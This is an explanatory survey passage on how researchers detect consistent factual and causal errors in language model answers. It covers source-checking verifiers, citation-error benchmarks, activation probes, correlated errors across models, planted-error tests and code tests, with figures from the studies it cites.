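Another kind of test needs neither a source nor data. *Nuance Matters* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models apply their own causal judgements consistently. A model receives a cause, an effect, a supporter that makes the effect more likely to follow, and a defeater that makes it less likely. If the claim is that coffee prevents strokes, a supporter might be that coffee lowers blood pressure, and a defeater might be that the person adds a lot of sugar.

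The model writes two weaker and two stronger versions of each, which gives five supporters and five defeaters. It then ranks all ten from the strongest defeater to the strongest supporter. The researchers compare this ranking with the order that the model was supposed to follow when writing them, using Kendall's tau:

τ = 1 − 2D

where D is the share of pairs in the wrong order, as in the MontageLie test. With five supporters, swapping two neighbours gives D = 0.1 and τ = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, and random ranking gives about 0. A separate score measures how often supporters rank above defeaters, where random ranking gives about 0.5.

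Across 1,970 pairs of causes and effects, GPT-4o scored 0.96 at separating supporters from defeaters. It was much worse at judging their strength, with a tau of 0.32 among supporters and 0.23 among defeaters, so it put about 66% of pairs of supporters and 61% of pairs of defeaters in the intended order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at judging strength of the 21 models, all from 2024 or earlier, with taus of 0.61 and 0.44.

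A low score shows that something is inconsistent, but not which step went wrong. The model may have ranked the factors badly, or it may have written a "stronger" version that was no stronger.

A model can score high even if the causal claim is false. It could put lower blood pressure among the supporters and added sugar among the defeaters every time, in the same order, even if coffee had no effect on strokes. The test would miss this stable error, as a consistency check would.

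## What does checking against sources catch?

A source check compares a model's answer with documents instead of with the model's other answers, so it can find stable errors. If a model names Marsh and Oduya (2021) all ten times, a catalogue search will still fail to find the paper. What else a source check finds depends on what the checker asks:

- Does the cited source exist?
- Does it support the claim?
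- Is the claim true, given all the evidence?

In the coffee passage, searching for the sources exposes the false citation to Marsh and Oduya, and reading the 2019 study exposes the incorrect 15% figure. But if the claim that coffee prevents strokes had appeared in the study itself, a checker would find the error only by asking whether the evidence justifies the claim. A true claim can also come with an invented or irrelevant citation.

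### From a text to a verdict

Most automatic source checks split the text into atomic claims, restore any context the claims lost, search for documents, judge whether the documents support each claim, and combine the verdicts. Each step can introduce mistakes. Two widely used checks of this kind are SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) and VeriScore.

SAFE splits a text into claims and tries to check every one. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) object in *VERISCORE* that many sentences cannot be shown to be true or false, so their program, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), each of these describes a single event or state, including the time and place details that identify it. VeriScore would therefore probably skip the advice that everyone over 60 should drink coffee, although that sentence contains one of the passage's higher-level errors.

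Splitting too finely can remove the conditions that make a claim true. "In a study of nurses aged 30 to 55, coffee drinkers had 5% fewer strokes" might become "the study was of nurses" and "coffee drinkers had 5% fewer strokes", and the second claim seems to apply to everyone. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) compared ways of splitting, using the same small language model and verifier. The model produced about 11 claims from a single sentence with instructions from FActScore, an older checker, and two or three with VeriScore's. The final verdicts were also better with VeriScore's instructions, with an average F1 of 69.8 out of 100 compared with 65.5 for FActScore's. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

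Magomere and colleagues also told the model to list causal, temporal and other relations before splitting, so that the claims would preserve them. This method scored 69.2, no better than VeriScore, but training the model for the task raised the score to 71.8.

**Restoring context.** A program must replace "they" with "coffee drinkers" before anyone can search for a claim such as "they had 15% fewer". VeriScore gives its model a few neighbouring sentences to do this, but the model sometimes adds too much, and the verifier would then be checking something that the answer never stated. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) used two language models to examine the claims that VeriScore extracted from 200 long answers. The models rated 97% to 98% of the claims as understandable alone, but 3% to 4% as not following from the original text.

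**Searching.** For each claim, SAFE writes a query, collects snippets from Google's results and repeats this five times before deciding. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HALLUHARD* that these snippets may leave out evidence in a table, a footnote or a later section. SAFE can then reject a true claim because the relevant passage never appeared, or accept a false one because an ambiguous snippet seemed to confirm it.

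A verifier typically judges each claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Many tests merge the last two into "unsupported", so that label also covers true claims for which the verifier found no evidence.

Many systems count a sentence as supported only if every claim in it is supported, so the more claims a true sentence is split into, the more likely it is to be wrongly rejected. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another. A true sentence then has a 0.95³, or 86%, chance of passing if it is split into three claims, and a 57% chance if it is split into 11.

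VeriScore scores a whole answer by the F1 of its precision and recall. If S of the answer's N claims are supported, precision is S/N. Recall is S/K, capped at 1, where K is the number of supported claims expected in a good answer. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, sets K to the median across the answers it compares.

Suppose K is 10. An answer with four claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, so it scores 0.57. An answer with 12 claims, nine of them supported, has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.9, so it scores 0.82. The formula stops models from scoring well by writing very little, but it can mislead someone looking for errors, because the higher-scoring answer contains three unsupported claims and the other contains none.

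### Real sources that do not support the claim

HalluHard, the test by Fan and colleagues, measures how often models' citations fail. Its 950 opening questions are split into 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model generates two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the model under test has to cite sources for its factual claims. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 questions from each of the first three subjects and checked up to five claims per answer.

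The checking program searches for the cited source, opens the web page or PDF, and selects the passages closest to the claim. It records an error if the source does not exist or does not support the claim. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so for those the program looks for invented software packages and functions, and counts the whole answer as wrong if it finds one.

The table shows the error rates for two of the models, with and without web search.

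| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |

Even the best of the 17 configurations, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an error rate of about 30%. This average mixes two measures, because the programming column counts answers and the others count claims. A true claim with a bad citation also counts as an error, so the rate is not the share of what the model wrote that was false. The questions were deliberately hard, and both companies have released newer models since.

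Web search reduced errors most in research and medicine. It made little difference in law for GPT-5.2 or in programming for Claude, where error rates rose slightly.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues separated citations that had a problem with the source itself from those whose source did not support the claim. A claim could fail in both ways.

| Model | Source missing or wrong | Claim not supported |
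|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | 6% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7% | 30% |

With web search, the models rarely cited a source that did not exist, but the cited source did not support about half of GPT-5.2's claims. In one example from the paper, a model cites a real set of test questions called SimpleQA and writes that it covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the source requires questions whose answers do not change over time. A reader who only confirmed that SimpleQA exists would miss this error.

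Fan and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 did worse than Claude because it cited more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopaedia-style pages. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

The checking program makes mistakes too. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten research answers. They agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The program matched their joint verdict 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. Opening the documents therefore seems to help, although the difference is only seven or eight claims.

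### Snippets and whole documents

HalluHard checks claims against the sources that the model cited. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) checks them against the wider scientific literature. Its test set, part of DeepFact-Bench, contains 621 sentences from 15 long research reports that AI systems wrote on subjects such as public health and control theory. A sentence counts as supported only if reliable sources back every part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. The researchers planted errors in 120 of the sentences. Of the sentences they left unchanged, 27% were unsupported.

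Huang and colleagues also built a verifier, DeepFact-Eval. It reads the whole report for context on the sentence it is checking, then writes several search queries. A cheaper model summarises each document it finds. DeepFact-Eval then uses follow-up questions about each document to recover details the summary left out, and searches again if the evidence is still insufficient.

The next table compares it with four snippet-based systems and with GPT-Researcher, an agent designed to write research reports. All used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, except in the last row. The share of unsupported sentences flagged is estimated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

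| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported sentences approved | Unsupported sentences flagged | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37% | about 77% | negligible |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51% | about 61% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | about 80% | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58% | about 59% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | about 22% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten sentences at once | 76.3% | 89% | about 56% | $0.21 |
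| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88% | about 76% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 92% | about 80% | not given |

Judging from the published figures, about 61% of the sentences were supported. A program that approved every sentence would therefore have been right more often than any of the four snippet-based systems, though it would have found no errors.

VeriScore and SAFE flagged about as many of the unsupported sentences as DeepFact-Eval did, but they also flagged around 60% of the supported sentences, compared with 12% for DeepFact-Eval. As a result, fewer than half of their flags were correct, compared with about 80% of DeepFact-Eval's.

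Huang and colleagues explain that a claim in a research report rarely matches a single sentence in a source. The evidence may be spread across the methods, a table and the discussion, and the program tends to answer "unsupported" when the snippets do not contain it. GPT-Researcher made the opposite error, treating documents as support when they were only on the same topic. Searching more deeply raised its cost to $0.28 per sentence without improving its accuracy.

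Snippets may not explain the whole gap. The snippet-based systems judged atomic claims, and the researchers marked a sentence as unsupported if any of its claims failed, while DeepFact-Eval judged each sentence as a whole. The labels may also favour DeepFact-Eval, because experts revised them after reading verdicts from several verifiers, including two versions of DeepFact-Eval. It agreed with 85%, 82% and 55% of the labels on three older tests, which it had not influenced. The team re-examined many disagreements and attributed most of them to faulty or ambiguous labels.

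Checking a 300-sentence report one sentence at a time would cost about $350 at the December 2025 prices the team used. Checking ten related sentences together would cut this to about $63 but miss more errors.

### Checking the links between facts

A program that checks claims one by one can miss errors in how true claims are connected, as FActScore did with the reordered stories in MontageLie. Several research groups have tried to check the connections as well.

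Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2025), in *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking*, compare the chains of events in a claim with those in the evidence. Their program extracts pairs of events from each, where one event causes, prevents, enables or is intended to cause the other. It then matches events between the claim and the evidence and applies a set of rules.

Suppose the claim is that daily exercise causes muscle fatigue, and the evidence is that daily exercise activates recovery mechanisms, which prevent muscle fatigue. The program joins the two steps in the evidence:

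exercise → causes → recovery → prevents → fatigue

It concludes that exercise prevents fatigue. Since its rules do not allow one event to both cause and prevent another, it rejects the claim.

Rules like these make the reasoning easy to inspect, but they are too simple to describe many real causes. Exercise can tire someone's muscles today and make fatigue less likely next month. Joining steps is also risky, because even if coffee lowered blood pressure and lower blood pressure prevented strokes, coffee might raise the risk of stroke in some other way.

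The researchers tested the program on 86 pairs of claims and evidence that they had selected because the rules could apply to them. Its F1 was 0.50, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4o mini on the same pairs, some of which GPT-4o mini may have seen in training. On a broader set of real-world claims, the program often gave no verdict, and its F1 was at most 0.29 when missing verdicts counted as failures.

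Some failures came from missing background knowledge. The program had evidence that non-ionising radiation does not cause infertility, but it could not use this to reject the claim that 5G causes infertility because it lacked the information that 5G uses non-ionising radiation. It also handled double negatives poorly.

In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to find errors and name their type. They planted errors in summaries of news and encyclopaedia articles, including "discourse-link" errors, which reverse a causal or temporal relation. For example, "the road closed because the river flooded" might become "the river flooded because the road closed".

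The table compares the results for discourse-link errors with those for entity errors, such as a wrong name.

| Model | Entity errors identified | Discourse-link errors identified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 27% |
| InFi-Checker, based on Llama | 90% | 87% |
| InFi-Checker, based on Qwen | 92% | 89% |

The general-purpose models did very badly on reversed links, but they had to name the right type of error to score, so a model that noticed the reversal and called it a "predicate error" would get no credit. Judging by the percentages, the test probably contained only about 30 discourse-link errors.

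InFi-Checker had an advantage on the planted errors because it had trained on errors that the researchers created in the same way. On FRANK, a set of summaries in which people had labelled the errors, the Qwen version scored 77.2% and GPT-5 scored 76.5%. On six other tests that required only a judgement of whether a text was supported, GPT-5 did slightly better, with an average F1 of 85.9 against 83.7. The large gap on planted errors is therefore weak evidence of how well InFi-Checker would find causal errors in ordinary answers.

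*SynClaimEval* gives another reason for caution about planted errors. In it, Elaraby and Maheswari (2025) used GPT-4o to write true claims about long documents and then corrupt some of them, for example by adding a negation or reversing an argument. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.97 when checking these claims, but only 0.71 on sentences from generated summaries and 0.81 on claims about financial reports. The three tests also differ in subject and in the proportion of wrong claims, so the lower scores may not be due only to how the errors were made.

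TriQua, the system that Liu and colleagues built, keeps conditions attached to the facts they modify. It represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and adds qualifiers for details such as time, place or cause. For a sentence about France's population, it might store:

- the core fact: France has a population of 64.5 million;
- a time qualifier: 2026;
- a scope qualifier: excluding overseas departments.

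The verifier receives the whole fact and marks which parts are wrong, and each part counts equally towards the score. If only the year is wrong in a sentence with three parts, the sentence scores 2/3. VeriScore would give the same sentence 0 because it treats the whole sentence as one claim.

On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores differed from scores based on human labels by an average of 0.082, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore. The improvement is small, and biographies are a poor test of causal claims.

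Partial credit can also make a serious error of scope look minor. Suppose a model applies the nurses study to people over 60. TriQua could mark the age as wrong but would still give the sentence credit for its core fact. If the model left out the age, TriQua would have no qualifier to check.

Splitting a claim may not be worthwhile when it is short and the evidence is already at hand. Liu and colleagues found that asking about the whole claim worked better than any method that split it, for both models they tested. Compared with TriQua, one of the splitting methods, the advantage was small for the larger model (an F1 of 86.2 against 85.9) but clearer for the smaller one (87.6 against 83.5). TriQua rejected too many true claims, partly because it rejected a whole claim if it rejected any part.

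### When the source makes the same mistake

All these methods compare a claim with a text, so a verifier can correctly answer "supported" even when the claim is unjustified. This is probably common with causal claims, which often appear in the conclusions of observational studies of people.

Huang and colleagues describe a similar failure with a simpler claim. A report stated that some researchers train special models to score long texts, citing a paper that attributes such a model to an earlier study. DeepFact-Eval found the passage in the cited paper and approved the claim. A human checker read the earlier study and found that it had used existing language models as judges rather than training a special one.

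Searching beyond the cited source can expose some of these errors. SciFact, one of the older tests, labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The label is too broad because it relies on a single abstract, which found no convincing link for common variants of the gene. DeepFact-Eval rejected the claim after consulting other research, which links some rare variants to a higher risk.

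A second SciFact claim is harder to settle. The claim is that drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The study behind the label found no increase. DeepFact-Eval rejected the claim because newer studies, which followed patients for longer, reported a modest rise in cardiovascular disease. But those studies also counted conditions such as high blood pressure, so they do not directly contradict a claim about serious events. Choosing between the label and DeepFact-Eval's verdict requires a judgement about which outcomes and study designs matter.

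Several sources that agree may not help either, because they can all repeat the conclusion of one study. A verifier is also limited to existing research, so it can't check a claim about coffee against a randomized trial if nobody has run one.

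## Can other models or a model's internal states reveal stable errors?

When a model gives the same answer every time, a consistency check finds no disagreement. But the model's computation may still differ between right and wrong answers, and a second model may not make the same mistake. Researchers have tried to use both differences to find stable errors.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose lists contain at least 768 numbers.

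A probe usually reads the list for the last token of an answer, because by then the model has processed the question and the whole answer. To train a probe, researchers run many questions and answers through the model, record the activations and label each answer right or wrong. They then fit a small classifier, often by logistic regression:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations. Training sets the weights w₁, w₂ and so on and the constant b, but doesn't change the language model. Suppose there were only two activations, 1 and 2, with weights of 1.5 and −1 and b = −0.5. The sum would be −1, so the probe would give the answer a 27% chance of being right.

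An even simpler probe averages the activations for right and wrong answers separately, then checks which average a new answer's activations are closer to. After Cho and colleagues condensed each answer's activations to a few numbers, this probe worked about as well as logistic regression. With 400 labelled examples from Qwen2 7B, it reached an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.894 for logistic regression.

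A probe might pick up something that merely accompanies right answers, such as their length. A probe that used only length scored 0.54, so length explains little of the result. Cho and colleagues also pushed Qwen2 7B's activations along the probe's direction while the model answered questions. Its error rate was 61% when they pushed one way and 52% when they pushed the other. Pushing along random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. The probe's direction therefore seems to affect what the model writes, though only modestly.

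### Misconceptions in TruthfulQA

Cho and colleagues tested probes on TruthfulQA, where models' errors are often stable. Across 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. For four of the models, the paper compares probes with methods that use only the model's output:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Asking the model whether the answer is true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
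| GPT-2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

The probes had no such advantage on ordinary questions. Asking Qwen2 7B whether an answer was true scored 0.93 to 0.95 on three other sets, which covered science, common sense and fact-checking. Comparing activations with the two averages scored 0.91 to 0.97 on the same sets.

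The gap on TruthfulQA might be smaller in practice than in this test, because the researchers supplied a right and a wrong answer to each question instead of letting the model write its own. Semantic entropy normally gives each question one score, so it can't separate two supplied answers. The probes' scores show that activations differ between a myth and the truth when researchers supply both, but not that a probe would detect the myth in the model's own writing.

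Tan and colleagues did test probes on the models' own answers, so their lower scores for stable errors are probably a better guide.

### Adding a second model's activations

Tan and colleagues raised these scores with a cross-model probe. They pass the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, which reads them without writing anything. A separate probe on the verifier's activations then produces its own error score, and a weighted average combines the two:

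score = (1 − λ) × s_M + λ × s_V

Here s_M is the score from the model that wrote the answer, s_V is the score from the verifier, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to work best on a separate set of examples. If s_M is 0.3, s_V is 0.8 and λ is 0.6, the combined score is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.60.

The table gives the range of AUROCs for stable errors across four models and two question sets, one on trivia and one on science.

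| Where the probe was trained | First model only | With verifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.015–0.082 |
| The other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.79–0.88 | 0.050–0.100 |

Much of the gain seems to come from using a larger model. For Qwen2.5 7B's stable errors on science questions, a probe on the model's own activations scored 0.825, while a probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874. Combining the two raised the score only to 0.879. When Qwen2.5 72B was the verifier, the best λ was 1, so Qwen2.5 7B's activations added nothing. Combining models of different kinds did help when the verifier was small, raising the score for Llama 3.2 3B from 0.813 to 0.845.

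People who rely on commercial models usually can't see the models' activations, but they could still run an open verifier on the answers, since it needs only the text.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a version that needs no labelled examples. A second model calculates how probable each token of the answer is, and the method flags answers with high perplexity. However, if the second model would have made the same mistake, the wrong answer will have low perplexity and the method won't flag it.

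### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Tan and colleagues justify the cross-model probe with their finding that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's stable errors. Larger studies suggest that models share far more mistakes than this.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

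These figures can be consistent with the 9.6%. The 60% is a share of the questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of all the questions where Qwen made stable errors, including those that Llama got right. If Llama had been wrong on 16% of the questions where Qwen made stable errors, and had given the same wrong answer as Qwen on 60% of those, the overlap would have been 0.16 × 0.6, or 9.6%. A second model can therefore expose many errors by being right more often. Multiple-choice questions also raise agreement, because they offer few wrong answers.

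More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Ding's small comparison with GPT-4.1 suggests the same for some newer models. Besides the overlap with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Haiku 4.5 on 67% of the questions they both missed (31% expected by chance) and the same as Opus 4.7 on 50% (27% expected). The Opus result is based on 12 questions and may be due to chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

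Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested directly whether choosing a model from a different family helps. They measured how often two models both accept the same false claim, which depends on their error rates and on how strongly their errors are correlated:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, the team's average within families for one kind of probe, both would accept 9.8%. With 0.26, the average across families, both would accept 8.2%. Cutting each model's error rate to 15% would reduce shared errors more than this drop in correlation does, to 6.8% even at the higher correlation.

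The measured benefit was even smaller. Across 15 open models and five datasets, pairs of models from the same family accepted 9.8% of false claims together, and mixed pairs accepted 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs, at 8.9% against 8.4%.

Using probes to read the models' activations did not make their errors more independent either. Two probes accepted the same false claim 9.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the models' written answers, but only because the probes were more accurate, and their errors were about as correlated as those in the written answers.

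Gorbett and colleagues also used pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. This could expose some errors that rewording misses, since a model might accept "coffee prevents strokes" in every wording and also accept "coffee does not prevent strokes". The method misses the error if the model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset.

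### How much nine votes are worth

If models share errors, consulting more models adds less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Semantic entropy and source checks rely on the same kind of judgement. The study treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct label for each of the 1,000 sentence pairs.

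Kohli estimated the number of independent votes as

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of these. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. Unanimity was still useful evidence, since a typical judge was right on only about 68% of all pairs. Part of the shortfall may also come from the labels, because the 100 people often disagreed with each other. Some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

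The majority vote scored only slightly higher than the best single model on this test, at 72.0% against 71.8%, and scored lower on two related tests. In the Colombian law test, the vote among the 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote doesn't show which one.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found some open-ended problems in maths, coding and science that none of them solved. On multiple-choice tests, at least one model was almost always right, even when the test used the same science questions with options added. With four options and 67 models, at least one is likely to pick the right answer, if only by guessing. Multiple-choice tests may therefore make a panel of models look more useful than it would be for checking free text.

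Disagreement between models is a more useful signal than agreement. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes how its testers found the first wrong translation that had gone unnoticed. They had tried a second model to save money, and it disagreed with the first on one item.

### Subjects the probe was not trained on

Probes trained on one kind of question can fail badly on another. Cho and colleagues trained probes for eight models on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on the science, common-sense and fact-checking questions. The average AUROC for each model ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, so several probes did no better than guessing. On HaluEval, a set of questions with passages attached, the scores were 0.18 to 0.47, so the probes tended to rate right answers as more suspect than wrong ones.

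The activations still contained useful information about HaluEval. New probes trained on that set scored 0.99, but the pattern they used had almost nothing in common with the one from TruthfulQA. Training on several sets together raised the average score on unfamiliar sets to between 0.73 and 0.91 for five instruction-tuned models. It barely helped the three GPT-2 models, which are smaller and not instruction-tuned.

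Tan and colleagues saw a much smaller drop when they trained a probe on trivia and tested it on science, or the reverse. Both sets consist of short factual questions, so the training and test data probably differed less.

Gorbett and colleagues' detector for shared errors had a similar problem. It ranks the claims that two models both accept by how likely they are to be false, and its AUROC fell from 0.82 on familiar datasets to 0.64 on new ones. Activations from one model worked as well as activations from both. A more accurate probe, trained only to separate true claims from false ones, scored 0.90 on the familiar datasets, so improving the probe helped more than adding a second model.

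A probe also has to be trained separately for each model. When Cho and colleagues transferred probes between GPT-2 and Qwen2 7B, the probes scored 0.44 to 0.48. All of these tests used short claims or answers with known labels. Training a probe for claims like "coffee prevents strokes" would require many causal claims that experts had already judged, and the probe's accuracy on trivia would be little evidence of its accuracy on causal claims.

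### Finding planted errors in research papers

A model can also act as a critic that points out errors in a text, but shared errors affect critics too. Kim, Garg and colleagues used several models as judges, each of which marked another model's answer as right when it matched its own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted the mistakes they shared, and underrated more accurate ones.

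*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested critics on whole research papers containing errors that undermine the main claims. The researchers started with 623 papers accepted at a machine learning conference in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each listed every paper's claims, then rewrote passages so that a claim no longer held. If a model could later find an error it had planted, the researchers discarded that error. This and other filters removed 68% of Gemini's errors and 95% of GPT-5's. The final test has 713 altered papers, each with one planted error. Human annotators examined 118 of the errors and judged 110 valid.

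Five models then read the papers as PDFs and returned up to ten suspicious passages, in order of importance. The table shows how often at least one passage matched the planted error.

| Model | First guess | First three | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
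| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

The last column favours models that guess more. GPT-5 typically returned nine passages, Claude five and Gemini four. Their scores are closer when only the first three guesses count. The test doesn't measure how many of the other passages were false alarms, but someone using GPT-5 would have had to check about nine passages per paper and would still have missed the planted error 61% of the time.

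The scores are low partly because the filters kept only errors that one strong model had already missed. They also date from late 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

### Judging the strength of evidence

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) is closer to the problem of causal claims. It uses 24 papers relevant to the open question of whether a virus similar to one found in mice causes breast cancer in humans. Three experts and four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) assessed each paper.

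The models rated the strength of the evidence on a scale from 1 to 5, and most of their ratings matched the experts' consensus or differed from it by one level. The Gemini models tended to be slightly more generous and GPT-5 slightly stricter.

The two Gemini models did worse when they had to apply ten criteria for deciding whether a microbe causes cancer. One paper only compared changes in mouse populations with changes in breast cancer rates, a correlation that can have many other explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the paper as meeting eight of the ten criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Flash counted it as meeting all ten. The two models agreed closely on a causal judgement that the evidence didn't support.

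The models also had trouble finding contradictions within a paper. A human evaluator had identified 13, and no model found more than one of these when reading the full papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro did find three that the evaluator had missed, and GPT-5 found five, but the models also reported some contradictions that did not exist. When the researchers supplied only the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12 of the 13, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 11 and GPT-5 Nano found nine. The researchers attribute the difference to the length of the papers, but supplying only the relevant passages also revealed where the contradictions were.

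When asked about a paper's limitations, the experts tended to name different, complementary ones. The models' lists overlapped much more with one another, as scored by GPT-5. The models also often missed the same issues, such as whether the sample was large enough.

Similar lists can still be accurate. The researchers examined 246 answers in which a model added something the experts had not mentioned, and the paper supported the addition in 237 of them. Agreement between models is therefore some evidence that a limitation they name is real, but very weak evidence that they have named all the important ones. If two models both fail to mention that a study was too small, comparing their lists will not reveal the omission. A second expert is more likely than a second model to mention something the first left out.

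## When can calculation, data or proof settle a claim?

A user can check some claims without relying on a second model, which may share the first one's mistakes, or on documents, which may repeat them. For example, recalculating a percentage can expose an error even when the model repeats it consistently. But passing such a check often establishes only a weaker claim than the original.

### Recomputing a figure

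In the nurses example, 95 of 6,000 coffee drinkers and 100 of 6,000 other nurses had strokes, so coffee drinkers had 1 − 95/100 = 5% fewer strokes, not 15% fewer as the model claimed.

A matching recomputation confirms only that the figure follows from the inputs by the chosen formula. The inputs may still be wrong, and another formula may suit the question better. For example, the same data show that coffee drinkers had 5% fewer strokes and that their stroke rate was 0.08 percentage points lower. Both figures are correct, but the first sounds much more impressive.

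### Running code against tests

Programmers test code by running it on inputs whose correct output they know. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, gave four models 50 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source software. Each model tried to fix each bug five times, and a program ran the project's tests on every proposed fix.

GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, but only 44% passed the tests. On 19 of the 50 bugs, all five patches failed. Mehta found that failed patches for the same bug were much more alike than patches for different bugs, and concluded that the model misread the bug report in the same way each time. The comparison is weak evidence, because two patches for one bug often change the same part of the code anyway. Still, the tests exposed failures that recurred in every run.

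Passing a set of tests shows only that the code gives the expected output on the tested inputs. Suppose a program is meant to compare stroke rates but compares the numbers of strokes instead, ignoring the size of each group. If every test uses two groups of 6,000, the program will pass them all.

Code patches often pass tests despite being wrong. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Proof* that about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.8's patches that passed every hidden test were still flawed. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 patches that had seemed correct. Running all the developers' tests showed that 68 were wrong. A second method, which compared each patch's behaviour with that of a reference patch on newly generated inputs, flagged 260 patches, including 215 that the developers' tests had not caught.

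When people examined 77 of the flagged patches, they judged 22 wrong and four correct, and were uncertain about the other 51. A new input can show that two patches behave differently without showing which behaviour the developers wanted.

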